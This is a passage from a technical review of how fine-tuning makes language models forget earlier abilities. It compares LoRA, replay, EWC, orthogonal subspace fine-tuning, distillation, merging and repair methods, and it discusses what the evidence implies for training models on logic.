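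Unlike LoRA, weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, left forgetting at about the same level as plain full fine-tuning. When the models wrote 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem, the LoRA models produced more distinct solutions than the fully fine-tuned models but fewer than the base model. This fits the account that forgetting grows as a model's answers move further from the base model's.

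The team also examined how full fine-tuning changed the weights during continued pretraining on code. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with an input direction and an output direction (its singular vectors) and a strength (its singular value). Accounting for 90% of the variation in the weight changes took 10 to 100 times as many pieces as a typical LoRA adapter has. This may explain why LoRA learned less. But a good low-rank solution could still exist, since full fine-tuning isn't restricted to low-rank changes and could miss it.

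### When little forgetting means little learning

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports a much larger reduction in forgetting. Pandey fine-tuned BERT on four language tasks in a row, starting with RTE, a language inference test. Forgetting was measured as the average drop in accuracy on the first three tasks, from the end of training on each task to the end of the sequence. Over five runs, it averaged 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with rank-8 LoRA.

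Yet the LoRA models ended with the lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%. Working backwards shows why. Forgetting affects three of the four tasks, so the average accuracy just after learning each task was:

- Full fine-tuning: 64.5 + ¾ × 19.9 = 79.4%
- LoRA: 59.5 + ¾ × 0.6 = 60.0%

The LoRA models had learned far less to begin with. Always giving the most common answer would score roughly 60% on average across these four tests, so the LoRA models may have learned almost nothing to forget. The likely reason is that both methods used the same learning rate. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

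Pandey attributes the result to freezing weights rather than to the low rank of LoRA's updates. In a further test, forgetting fell sharply once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen, and training only the final classifier protected old tasks almost as well as LoRA did. That fits the arithmetic above, because a model forgets little when it barely changes.

### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods at about equal accuracy on the new task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model related to BERT, on six classification tasks, and LoRA caused less forgetting. They measured forgetting by how much worse the model became at predicting words in a sample of its pretraining text.

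They then looked for differences between the weights that full fine-tuning and LoRA produced in RoBERTa and in Biderman and colleagues' Llama models. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the strongest directions that a matrix already had. LoRA added strong new directions unlike any in the original matrix, which the team calls intruder dimensions. To find these, the team compared each of the ten strongest singular vectors of a fine-tuned matrix with every singular vector of the original, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). A vector counts as an intruder if its highest similarity is below a chosen threshold. LoRA produced intruders in Llama at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics produced none.

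To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the team weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made, and σuvᵀ is the intruder, with strength σ and directions u and v. The factor λ scales the intruder, so a value of 1 leaves it unchanged and 0 removes it. In a rank-256 Llama model trained on mathematics, setting λ to 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength instead increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruders cause part of the forgetting and that the new skill hardly depends on their full strength.

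Higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. With the scale α fixed at 8, the models learned their tasks as well as with α = 2r, but they had more intruder dimensions and forgot more. Measuring only accuracy on the new task would not have revealed either problem.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence. After each task, they merged the adapter by adding BA to the original weights, and started a new one. Performance on old tasks fell much faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks, as each task added its own intruder dimensions.

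Two differences between the studies may explain why this result seems to contradict Pandey's. In this experiment, LoRA had learned the first task as well as full fine-tuning had. Shuttleworth's team, unlike Pandey, also retrained the final classifier for each old task before testing performance on it.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

To find out when LoRA can learn as well as full fine-tuning, Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate each time. In supervised training on typical datasets of instructions or worked reasoning, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss. Lower ranks kept up at first, then fell behind after a number of steps that depended on the rank. The researchers interpret this as the adapter reaching its capacity.

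The match depends on several settings:

- *Layers.* Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even with as many trained weights. Rank-256 adapters on attention, with 0.25 billion weights, learned less than rank-128 adapters on the MLP matrices, with 0.24 billion.
- *Learning rate.* The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. For runs of under about 100 steps, it may be 15 times as high.
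- *Batch size.* In some cases, LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning did when each update used many examples, and raising the rank didn't help.
- *Rank.* The adapter needs enough weights for the information in the training data.

In RL on GSM8K and MATH, even rank-1 adapters matched the best accuracy of full fine-tuning, within experimental noise. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information RL provides. In supervised training, each token of the answer typically provides about one bit. In policy-gradient RL, all the information about whether an answer was good comes from its advantage, a single number. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, that number provides at most one bit, however long the answer is.

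The MATH run used about 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each, so it supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for the 8B Llama model has about 3 million weights. Earlier research found that networks can store about two bits per weight, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits. This comparison applies only to RL methods that learn from one final score. A method that rewards individual steps could supply more information per answer.

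Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these experiments, reports the same result for SmolLM3-3B. Over 500 steps of RL on mathematics, average reward rose along the same curve with a rank-1 adapter as with full fine-tuning, and the adapter used much less memory. Hugging Face recommends rank 256 for supervised training and ranks from 1 to 32 for RL. The comparison covers only one model and its reward during training, so it is more a check on the claim than a full replication.

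Neither source measured forgetting. Full fine-tuning with RL often causes little forgetting anyway, so LoRA may have little to prevent, and its main benefit may be that it takes fewer resources to train. In supervised training, following the advice on learning rates may even increase forgetting, because the best rate for learning is high, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found that high rates could make LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning. A practitioner who raises the rate to match full fine-tuning on the new task should therefore also test the model on old tasks.

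### Rank on paper and rank in use

Raising the rank gives an adapter more room, but training may not use all of it. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measure how much it does use with the effective rank:

Effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the adapter's total strength that lies in its i-th direction. If a rank-4 adapter spreads its strength evenly, each share is 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is about 2.6.

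They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of school mathematics, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa. A rank-512 adapter had an effective rank of 265. Higher ranks learned more and forgot more. Between ranks 4 and 512, perplexity on the new material fell from 6.10 to 4.38, but perplexity on Wiki text, a sample of ordinary pretraining material, rose from 13.6 to 15.5. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.)

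Sawada and Goyal then added a loss term that favors adapters whose strength is spread more evenly. The table compares methods at rank 896, the highest possible for the trained matrices.

| Method | New material | Wiki text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| LoRA with even-spread term, weight 0.01 | 4.38 | 15.3 |
| LoRA with even-spread term, weight 0.1 | 4.53 | 14.6 |
| LoRA with a limit on the adapter's size | 4.40 | 15.7 |
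| Full fine-tuning of the same matrices | 5.64 | 16.6 |
| Three much more restricted adapters | 9.7 to 11.5 | 13.0 to 13.2 |

The even-spread term improved both learning and retention. But limiting the adapter's size did almost as well and also raised the effective rank. The experiment therefore can't show whether the even spread or the smaller size helps. The benefit shrank at low ranks. At rank 4, the stronger weight made learning worse and did not clearly improve retention.

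Standard LoRA forgot more here than full fine-tuning did, although it also learned more, and the full fine-tuning figures come from a single run.

The study also complicates the account of intruder dimensions. Sawada and Goyal examined all the directions in three of the fine-tuned matrices, not just the strongest ten, and measured the share of total strength in directions without a close match in the original. It was 94% for full fine-tuning, 96% for standard LoRA and 97% for LoRA with the even-spread term, even though the last of these forgot far less than standard LoRA. New directions are therefore not harmful in themselves, though Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiment is still evidence that a few very strong ones are.

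### Where the adapter starts

Some variants start the adapter from components of the original matrix instead of from zero. PiSSA uses the components with the largest singular values to learn faster, while MiLoRA uses those with the smallest, on the theory that old knowledge depends on them least. Both freeze the rest of the matrix.

Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, tried starting the adapter from pieces in the middle of the list. They fine-tuned an image classifier on 11 new collections of pictures, then retested it on its original collection. Accuracy on the original collection fell by an average of 7.1 points with full fine-tuning, 8.8 with standard LoRA, 6.5 with PiSSA, and 2.6 when the adapter started a third of the way down the list. All four methods had about the same accuracy on the new collections.

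Tracing the changes showed that training either the strongest or the weakest pieces also disturbed the strongest original directions, which the old task relied on most. MiLoRA's reasoning therefore fails in this setting, because training the weakest pieces can damage the ones the old task needs, even if the weakest pieces themselves matter little to it.

With Llama-2-7B, starting from the middle pieces mainly improved learning. Accuracy on mathematics reached 42.5% to 43.0%, compared with 39.5% for PiSSA and 40.2% for MiLoRA at the settings their inventors recommend. PiSSA caused slightly less forgetting. At a higher learning rate, some PiSSA and MiLoRA runs failed, while runs starting from the middle pieces trained steadily. Quercia and colleagues conclude that the middle pieces give the best trade-off, but for language models the evidence is stronger for stable training than for reduced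 forgetting.

### Penalties that protect old abilities

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaLoRA, a method that estimates which of the adapter's weights matter most to the model's old abilities and penalises changes to them.

1. Before fine-tuning, it runs the model on a few examples of old tasks.
2. For each adapter weight, it squares the gradient of the loss on those examples and adds up the results. This gives an importance Fᵢ, which is high if changing the weight would quickly affect the old tasks.
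3. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty to the loss:

Penalty = (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

θᵢ is the weight's current value, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value, and λ sets the overall strength. If one weight has an importance of 100 and another has an importance of 1, moving the first by 0.1 costs as much as moving the second by 1.

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K at rank 16 and measured retention with the same three tests that Biderman and colleagues used. The table lists some methods at two settings, one chosen for retention and one for learning.

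| Method | Retention | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, for retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, for learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Same penalty on every weight, for retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Same penalty on every weight, for learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| MIGU, for retention | 63.8 | 25.3 |
| MiLoRA | 62.3 | 24.2 |

LaLoRA kept four points on old abilities that standard LoRA lost, and its mathematics score was lower by an amount well within the variation between runs. An equal penalty on every weight could protect old abilities just as well, but it reduced mathematics performance much more. LaLoRA's lead over MIGU, which updates only the weights linked to a layer's largest outputs, is smaller. With the setting chosen for retention, MIGU matched the GSM8K score of LaLoRA with the setting chosen for learning, and retained slightly more.

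The retention tests also supplied the examples for step 1, which favours LaLoRA. To check this, Sliwa and colleagues estimated importance using examples from one test at a time. Using WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone still reduced forgetting on all three tests. But all three concern common sense or school science, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty would also protect instruction following or programming.

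Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, directly limit the strength of each direction in the adapter. Their method, SCLoRA, takes the limit from the range of strengths in the original matrix, using the median, for example. To justify this, they prove that stronger directions make the new weights less plausible given the old data. But the size of that effect depends on the direction that affects the old task least. In a large network, some directions hardly affect the old task at all, so the proof may guarantee very little in practice.

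*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact theory for linear classifiers. It assumes that the old and new examples have almost nothing in common, and that training penalises the size of A and B with strength λ. If the new task has K classes with n examples each, the best adapter is zero whenever λ is at least 1/(K√n). For two classes with 100 examples each, this threshold is 0.05. The margin is the gap between the right class's score and the highest score among the other classes, relative to the size of the weights. Below the threshold, reducing λ increases the margin on the new task and decreases it on the old one.

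The theorem assumes a rank at least as high as the number of new classes, so the penalty, not the rank, determines the balance. Forgetting here is also much milder than when a language model stops following instructions. When the old and new examples have nothing in common, the adapter doesn't change the scores of old examples, so the classifier gives the same answers to them as before. Their margin shrinks only because the weights have grown.

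### What applies to logic

None of these experiments trained a model on formal proofs or logic puzzles. Biderman and colleagues used code and mathematics, and the RL results all come from mathematics. The closest tasks are language inference tests, such as RTE in Pandey's sequence and MultiNLI in Shuttleworth and colleagues' study. Both studies used small models that pick a label without writing out any reasoning. Bilgin and colleagues used LoRA for multi-hop logic, but they used separate rules for part of the reasoning.

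Thinking Machines Lab's counting method gives a rough estimate of the rank needed for logic. The 2024 ALT project trained on about 0.1 billion tokens of generated proofs. At one bit per token, that is at most 100 million bits, which would fill 50 million weights at two bits each. Adapters on every matrix of an 8B Llama model have about 2.7 million weights per unit of rank, so a rank of about 18 should be enough. The rank needed is probably lower, because ALT trained only on the answers and a model need not memorise each proof. For RL, eight answers to each of Logic-RL's roughly 5,000 puzzles supply at most 40,000 bits per pass if each answer is graded only as right or wrong, which a rank-1 adapter could easily hold.

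It is harder to predict how much a model would forget. Biderman and colleagues found that models forgot least after training on web pages about mathematics, which are mostly ordinary English, and more after training on code. Generated proofs are also in English, but they contain nonsensical statements, about loyal kettles or melting tariffs for example, that are unlike typical pretraining text. One could measure the forgetting by training adapters of several ranks on ALT's proofs and running ALT's 31 benchmarks before and after.

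### Whether a removable adapter can forget

A model with a LoRA adapter can still forget, even though LoRA never changes W₀. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly, but so does reloading a copy saved before full fine-tuning, and in neither case does this mean the fine-tuned model has forgotten nothing. LoRA's advantage is that keeping the base model alongside the fine-tuned one takes almost no extra storage.

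These studies tested the model with the adapter switched on, which is how people use it. In Sliwa and colleagues' experiment, standard LoRA retained four points less than LaLoRA, though both left W₀ unchanged.

A removable adapter is more useful if a system can switch it on only when needed. Thinking Machines Lab notes that one server can hold many adapters at once and use different ones for different requests. A service could send logic problems to the model with a logic adapter and everything else to the base model, so any forgetting caused by the adapter would not affect the other requests. The service would have to recognise which requests need the adapter, and some would need both versions. For example, someone who asks whether a contract's clauses contradict each other, and wants the answer in a set format, needs the adapter's deduction and the base model's instruction following.

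Merging removes this choice, though it makes the model slightly simpler to run. Under Xu and colleagues' assumptions, a weighted average of several adapters still classifies every task's examples correctly. But Shuttleworth and colleagues' six-task experiment shows the risk of training and merging adapters one after another, and they recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task.

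## Other ways to keep general abilities

LoRA restricts which changes training can make. Other remedies change the training data, penalise changes to the weights, keep the model's answers close to its old ones, or repair the model after training. Many need something the user of a downloaded model may not have, such as its original training data. Researchers have tried only a few of these remedies when training models on logic.

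### Mixing in old material

Replay puts the old task back into the loss. In the earlier two-weight example, training on the old and new tasks together would move both weights and reach (3, −1), which solves both tasks.

Reynolds tried this on Flan-T5-Base, the small model whose performance on language inference had collapsed after training on equations. Each update combined equations and MultiNLI examples in a fixed ratio, and every run went through all the equations three times.

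| Equations to language inference | Equations | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.1 | 81.0 |
| Equations only | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| 15:1 | 11.7 | 83.8 |
| 7:1 | 11.7 | 84.5 |
| 3:1 | 11.7 | 85.6 |
| 1:1 | 12.0 | 86.2 |
| Language inference only | 1.6 | 86.9 |

Mixing in even one old example for every 15 new ones prevented the collapse. A 1:1 mix did slightly better but doubled the number of updates, from about 4,600 to 9,200.

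Reynolds concludes that a model can specialise without losing its general abilities, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The replayed examples came from the same collection as the test, so the model was practising the skill that Reynolds measured. The experiment doesn't show whether this practice also protected other abilities, such as translation. The model also hardly learned to solve equations. Flan-T5-Large, which is about three times the size and was trained on two million equations, reached 90.8%, and mixing might do more harm in a model that has that much to learn. Each result comes from a single run.

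Companies rarely publish their pretraining data, so it is often unavailable for replay. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a substitute. The company wanted to teach Qwen3-8B the contents of internal company documents without weakening its ability to chat. It took prompts from Tulu 3, an open collection of conversations and instructions, had Qwen3-8B answer them, and mixed the answers into the training data. Qwen3-8B's own answers preserved its chat abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. In replay, the source of the answers therefore seems to matter more than their quality.

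Replay is harder to balance in RL, where a model may be earning separate rewards for reasoning, layout and perception. RECAP, the method that Phan and colleagues propose, adjusts the weight of each objective during training:

1. It averages the objective's loss over a recent window of updates and over the window before that. Dividing the earlier average by the later one gives c, which is above 1 if the loss has been falling.
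2. It divides the loss's standard deviation by the sum of the two averages to get i, a measure of instability.
3. It adds them to get a score, s = c + i, and sets the weight of objective k to λₖ = K exp(sₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T), where K is the number of objectives and T is 5 by default.

Suppose the model has mastered the layout of its answers (c = 1, i = 0), while its reasoning has stopped improving but still fluctuates (c = 1, i = 0.3). The weights are then 0.97 for layout and 1.03 for reasoning. The formula also gives a stuck objective no more weight than a mastered one if both are equally stable.

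The table compares several ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that got worse at segmentation after RL on reasoning alone. MathVerse is a benchmark of mathematics problems with diagrams.

| Training | Segmentation | MathVerse | Reading text in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 26.3 | 39.5 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 40.7 | 38.6 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 36.1 | 38.1 |
| Replay, equal weights, KL penalty | 65.1 | 34.0 | 39.6 |
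| RECAP | 67.2 | 40.8 | 39.7 |

Plain replay preserved segmentation but lost nearly five points in mathematics, while RECAP preserved both. It is odd that such small differences in weight should matter this much, and with one score per method, luck is hard to rule out. The replayed data also included RefCOCO, in which a model must locate whatever fits a description in an image, much as in the segmentation test. Phan and colleagues tested only 3B and 7B models that take images, and did not train them on logic puzzles in text.

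### Penalties on changing the weights

LaLoRA's penalty on important adapter weights comes from an older method for whole networks, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, give the loss as:

Loss = new task's loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

As in LaLoRA, Fᵢ is a weight's importance to the old task, estimated from old examples, and θᵢ* is the weight's value after training on that task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. The formula follows from treating the old task as evidence about what the weights should be. EWC approximates this evidence with a bell curve around the old values, and Fᵢ measures how narrow the curve is for each weight.

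The approximation treats each weight separately, so it can miss solutions in which changes to different weights offset each other. In the two-weight example, the old task depends equally on w₁ and w₂, so each has an importance of 1. With λ = 1, EWC settles at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, where both tasks have a loss of 0.5, although (3, −1) would solve both perfectly. Raising w₁ does not harm the old task if w₂ falls by the same amount, but EWC penalizes both changes.

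Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a new way for each new task. A penalty of equal strength on every weight preserved performance on the first task fairly well but kept the network from learning the second properly, whereas with EWC it learned both. They also tested EWC on sets of ten Atari games, where human-level play on all ten would score 10. A network with ordinary training never scored above 1 in total, but one with EWC learned to play several games.

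Recall Adam, the procedure that protected the models in the ALT project, goes back to the equal penalty. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, wanted a method that needed no pretraining data. Without old examples they could not estimate Fᵢ, so they gave every weight the same importance:

Penalty = (γ/2) Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Recall Adam gradually reduces the penalty so that it doesn't block new learning. It multiplies the new task's loss by λ(t) and the penalty by 1 − λ(t), where t counts updates and λ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))). With k = 0.05, the slowest setting tried, the penalty's share falls from about 92% to 8% over the hundred updates centred on t₀. Adam, the standard training algorithm, rescales each weight's gradient, which would penalise some weights less than others, so Recall Adam applies the penalty separately.

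Chen and colleagues say they cared only about getting better results on the new task. BERT-base improved by an average of 1.1 points across eight language tasks. The evidence that Recall Adam preserves old abilities in larger models comes mainly from the ALT project's runs with and without it. A lower learning rate might have prevented much of the loss by itself, but Morishita and colleagues did not report a run that used one in place of the penalty.

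### Protecting the strongest directions

Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT) lets every weight change but blocks some combinations of changes. It relies on the assumption that a matrix's strongest directions hold most of what the model knows and that the weakest are nearly spare. Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, found that removing many of the weakest directions barely affected performance. For each new task, OSFT works as follows:

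1. It splits every weight matrix into directions and ranks them by strength.
2. It decides how many to protect in each layer. Layers whose output closely resembles their input get more protection, on the theory that they pass on information that later layers need.
3. At each update, it removes part of the gradient G:

G_allowed = G − UUᵀGVVᵀ

The columns of U are the protected output directions, and those of V are the protected input directions. For example, if a 2 × 2 matrix's strongest input and output directions are both (1, 0), and the gradient has rows (4, 3) and (2, 1), the allowed gradient has rows (0, 3) and (2, 1). Only the 4, which links the protected input to the protected output, is removed, so the matrix's response to the input (1, 0) can still change.

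A July 2026 guide from Red Hat, whose researchers helped develop OSFT, recommends a setting that it describes as reserving roughly 70% of the model for existing abilities. But if OSFT protects 70% of the directions on each side, the published formula blocks only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the possible changes, so the protection is looser than the description suggests.

Nayak and colleagues trained T5-Large, which has fewer than a billion weights, on sequences of tasks, mostly classification. The table shows average accuracy on all the tasks at the end of the sequence. O-LoRA gives each task an adapter that avoids the directions earlier adapters used, and SLERP and TIES merge separately trained models.

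| Method | 5 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 28.5 | 7.4 |
| EWC | 48.7 | 45.1 |
| Replay | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| OSFT | 75.9 | 71.3 |
| SLERP merging | 43.1 | 2.2 |
| TIES merging | 37.1 | 6.9 |
| Training on all tasks together | 80.0 | 76.5 |

On TRACE, a harder sequence of eight tasks that includes code and arithmetic, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat averaged 48.4% with OSFT, 41.3% with O-LoRA and 23.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

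OSFT did not protect reasoning nearly as well. After TRACE, the model's MMLU score rose from 46.6% to 47.7%, but its score on school mathematics fell from 26.1% to 7.7%, and on BIG-Bench Hard from 40.2% to 34.2%. Nayak and colleagues nevertheless write that their method retains reasoning exceptionally well. Red Hat's guide warns that ordinary fine-tuning cut the mathematics score from 29% to 2%, but does not mention that the model trained with OSFT also lost most of its score.

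Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that performance drops sharply if OSFT protects the wrong number of directions. OSFT also needs some old data, because step 2 runs the model on samples from the previous task. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) points out that the original version therefore can't be used when those samples are no longer available.

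### Keeping the answers close to the old ones

The weights matter only through the answers they produce, so another approach is to constrain the answers. In RL the usual way is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

Objective = average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The training program needs a frozen copy of the base model, π₀, to calculate how likely that model would have been to write each answer. The setting β determines how much the program penalizes a response for diverging from π₀. Logic-RL set β to 0.001, so a response would have had to diverge by 100 nats to lose 0.1 points, compared with the 3 points earned by a right answer.

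A larger β can slow learning. When Phan and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.01 to equal-weight replay, the segmentation score stayed the same and the text-reading score rose by 1.5 points, but the MathVerse score fell by two. They also object, much as Luo and colleagues do, that the penalty usually covers only answers to the new task's prompts.

On-policy distillation avoids that problem by using general prompts. The student, the model in training, writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates the probability of every token in it. Each token then gets its own advantage:

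Advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30 and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is +1.39 and training makes it more likely. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began a mistaken line of thought. The final wrong answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding tokens.

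The method can require little computation. Thinking Machines used it to raise an 8B model's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates, and estimates that reaching the same score with more supervised training would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. That result is for learning mathematics, however. If the goal is to recover old abilities, the teacher has to be the model as it was before fine-tuning.

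*Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) applies the method to a model that had undergone long training on online shopping data. The model had become noticeably worse at following instructions, reasoning and conversation, even though the training had included some general language material. The developers could not replay the base model's pretraining data because it was proprietary. Instead, they had the shopping model answer general prompts and trained it towards the base model's token probabilities, while continuing the shopping tasks so that it would not lose what it had just learned.

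On-policy distillation can work only if the student still sometimes writes what the teacher would. Thinking Machines note that the method selects among answers the student can already produce, whereas SFT can introduce new ones. It should therefore be better at restoring abilities the student has stopped using than knowledge it has lost. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, success also depends on the two models having compatible ways of thinking, which favours using an earlier version of the student as the teacher.

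### Learning from a model that has seen the solution

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* defines self-distillation as training in which the teacher is the same model as the student, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. In a simple form, the model writes its own training answers before training, which brings them closer to how it usually answers. But Chen, Razin and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of a model's own answers can still cause severe forgetting.

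Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use fresh answers throughout. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), turns worked solutions into on-policy training:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, sees the question and a worked solution, with instructions to respond in its own way.
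3. Training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's.

In theory SDFT minimises KL(student‖teacher), though in practice the reverse direction worked best.

The method depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems unaided and 100% when its prompt included the matching solution. The researchers read 50 of its responses and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the model was not just copying the solution. They also measured KL divergence from the base model and found 1.26 nats for a model after ordinary SFT and 0.68 for the teacher. The second figure is for the training target, not the trained student, but it suggests that SDFT requires a smaller change.

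The team then trained one model on three tasks in turn, covering chemistry, medicine and tool use. With SDFT, the model kept its performance on earlier tasks, while with SFT, each skill declined once training on the next began. The method seems to suit generated proofs, since a program can supply a worked solution to every problem, but a small model may not be able to use a long proof well enough to act as the teacher.

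Other versions give the teacher different information, as *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) explains. In SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), the teacher receives feedback such as an error message from a failed program. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, trained a model on programming problems and reports that SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO. SFT on the teacher's successful answers learned less and forgot more. But in *Denser ≠ Better*, SDPO forgot more than GRPO and sometimes collapsed.

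The difference may come from how long the feedback loop between teacher and student runs. *Denser ≠ Better* covers continual training, and in SDPO the teacher changes along with the student. A quirk in the student's answers can enter the teacher's, which then reinforce it in the student. The paper concludes that self-distillation works when the teacher is stable and its feedback on individual tokens is reliable. Logic puzzles may not meet the second condition, because a wrong final answer does not show which step was wrong.

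### Repairing a model after training

Model merging is the way to restore lost abilities that takes the least compute. Its simplest form averages the weights of the base and fine-tuned models, which requires no data or further training. In the two-weight example, the base model has weights (1, 1) and the fine-tuned one approaches (3, 1). Their average, (2, 1), has a loss of 0.5 on both tasks, the same compromise that EWC reached. Averaging can only find points between the two models, so it cannot reach (3, −1).

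Merging has had mixed results with language models. Harmon and colleagues found that it "does not reliably mitigate forgetting", though they cite an earlier study in which averaging reduced the forgetting caused by RL on human preferences. In Nayak and colleagues' experiments, merging did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the 15-task sequence, but this was a harder use of the method because it involved combining many specialised models, not just restoring one.

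HyperRepair leaves the fine-tuned weights alone and adds a small network beside them. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, start from the problem that a merged model uses the same compromise for every prompt. Their side network decides from the prompt how much to correct:

Repaired state = fine-tuned state + g(x) · correction

The state is the list of numbers from which the model predicts its next token. The gate g(x) lies between 0 and 1. Training pushes the gate towards 1 on general prompts and towards 0 on prompts from the model's specialism, where the fine-tuned model should answer as before.

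Training a side network for every new model would be laborious, so a second network, called a hypernetwork, generates them.

1. The team fine-tuned copies of one base model on different subjects and trained a side network for each copy, using general questions with known answers.
2. They ran 150 general prompts through each copy and recorded how its internal activity differed from the base model's.
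3. They trained the hypernetwork to produce the right side network from that record.
4. For a model fine-tuned on a new subject, they made the same record and generated a side network in one pass, with no data from the new subject.

On three subjects outside the hypernetwork's training data, repaired versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 93.4% of the base models' general scores and kept 99.5% of their specialist scores. The 93.4% is relative to the base models' scores, so it doesn't show how much of the loss the repair recovered. If fine-tuning had cut a model's general score to 90% of the base model's, a rise to 93.4% would have recovered only about a third of the loss.

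The method needs other models fine-tuned from the same base. These experiments used nine for each hypernetwork, all with LoRA adapters for tasks such as classification and question answering. The gate could also work poorly with a model trained on logic, because a question about a contract may require both the new skill and the general ones.

### What each remedy requires

The last column of the table covers only training on logic in the studies described so far.

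| Remedy | Old data | Access to weights | Extra computation | Training on logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Yes, or the model's own answers | Training | More examples | LogicLLM, up to 33B |
| RECAP | Yes | Training | More examples | No, visual reasoning |
| EWC | Samples | Training, plus old copy | Estimating importance | No |
| Recall Adam | None | Training, plus old copy | Little | ALT, 8B and 70B |
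| OSFT | Samples from previous task | Training | Splitting every matrix for each task | No |
| KL penalty | None | Training, plus old copy | Running the old copy | Logic-RL, 7B |
| On-policy distillation | General prompts | Training, plus a teacher's token probabilities | Writing answers, running the teacher | No, mathematics |
| Self-distillation | None | Training | Writing answers, running the teacher | No |
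| Merging | None | Both models' weights | Almost none | No |
| HyperRepair | General questions with answers | Internal activity of both models and several others | Side network at every token | No |

Only Recall Adam has been tested directly, by training models on logic with and without it and comparing their other abilities. LogicLLM combined replay with logic training, and its MMLU scores held up. Logic-RL tested how the KL penalty affects learning, not forgetting.

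Most of the other evidence comes from small models. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' networks played Atari games, Reynolds's model had 250 million parameters, and the measured results for RECAP, OSFT and HyperRepair come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models often forget less even without a remedy, so a method that helps a small model may make little difference to a large one.

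## What can be done with models that users cannot fine-tune

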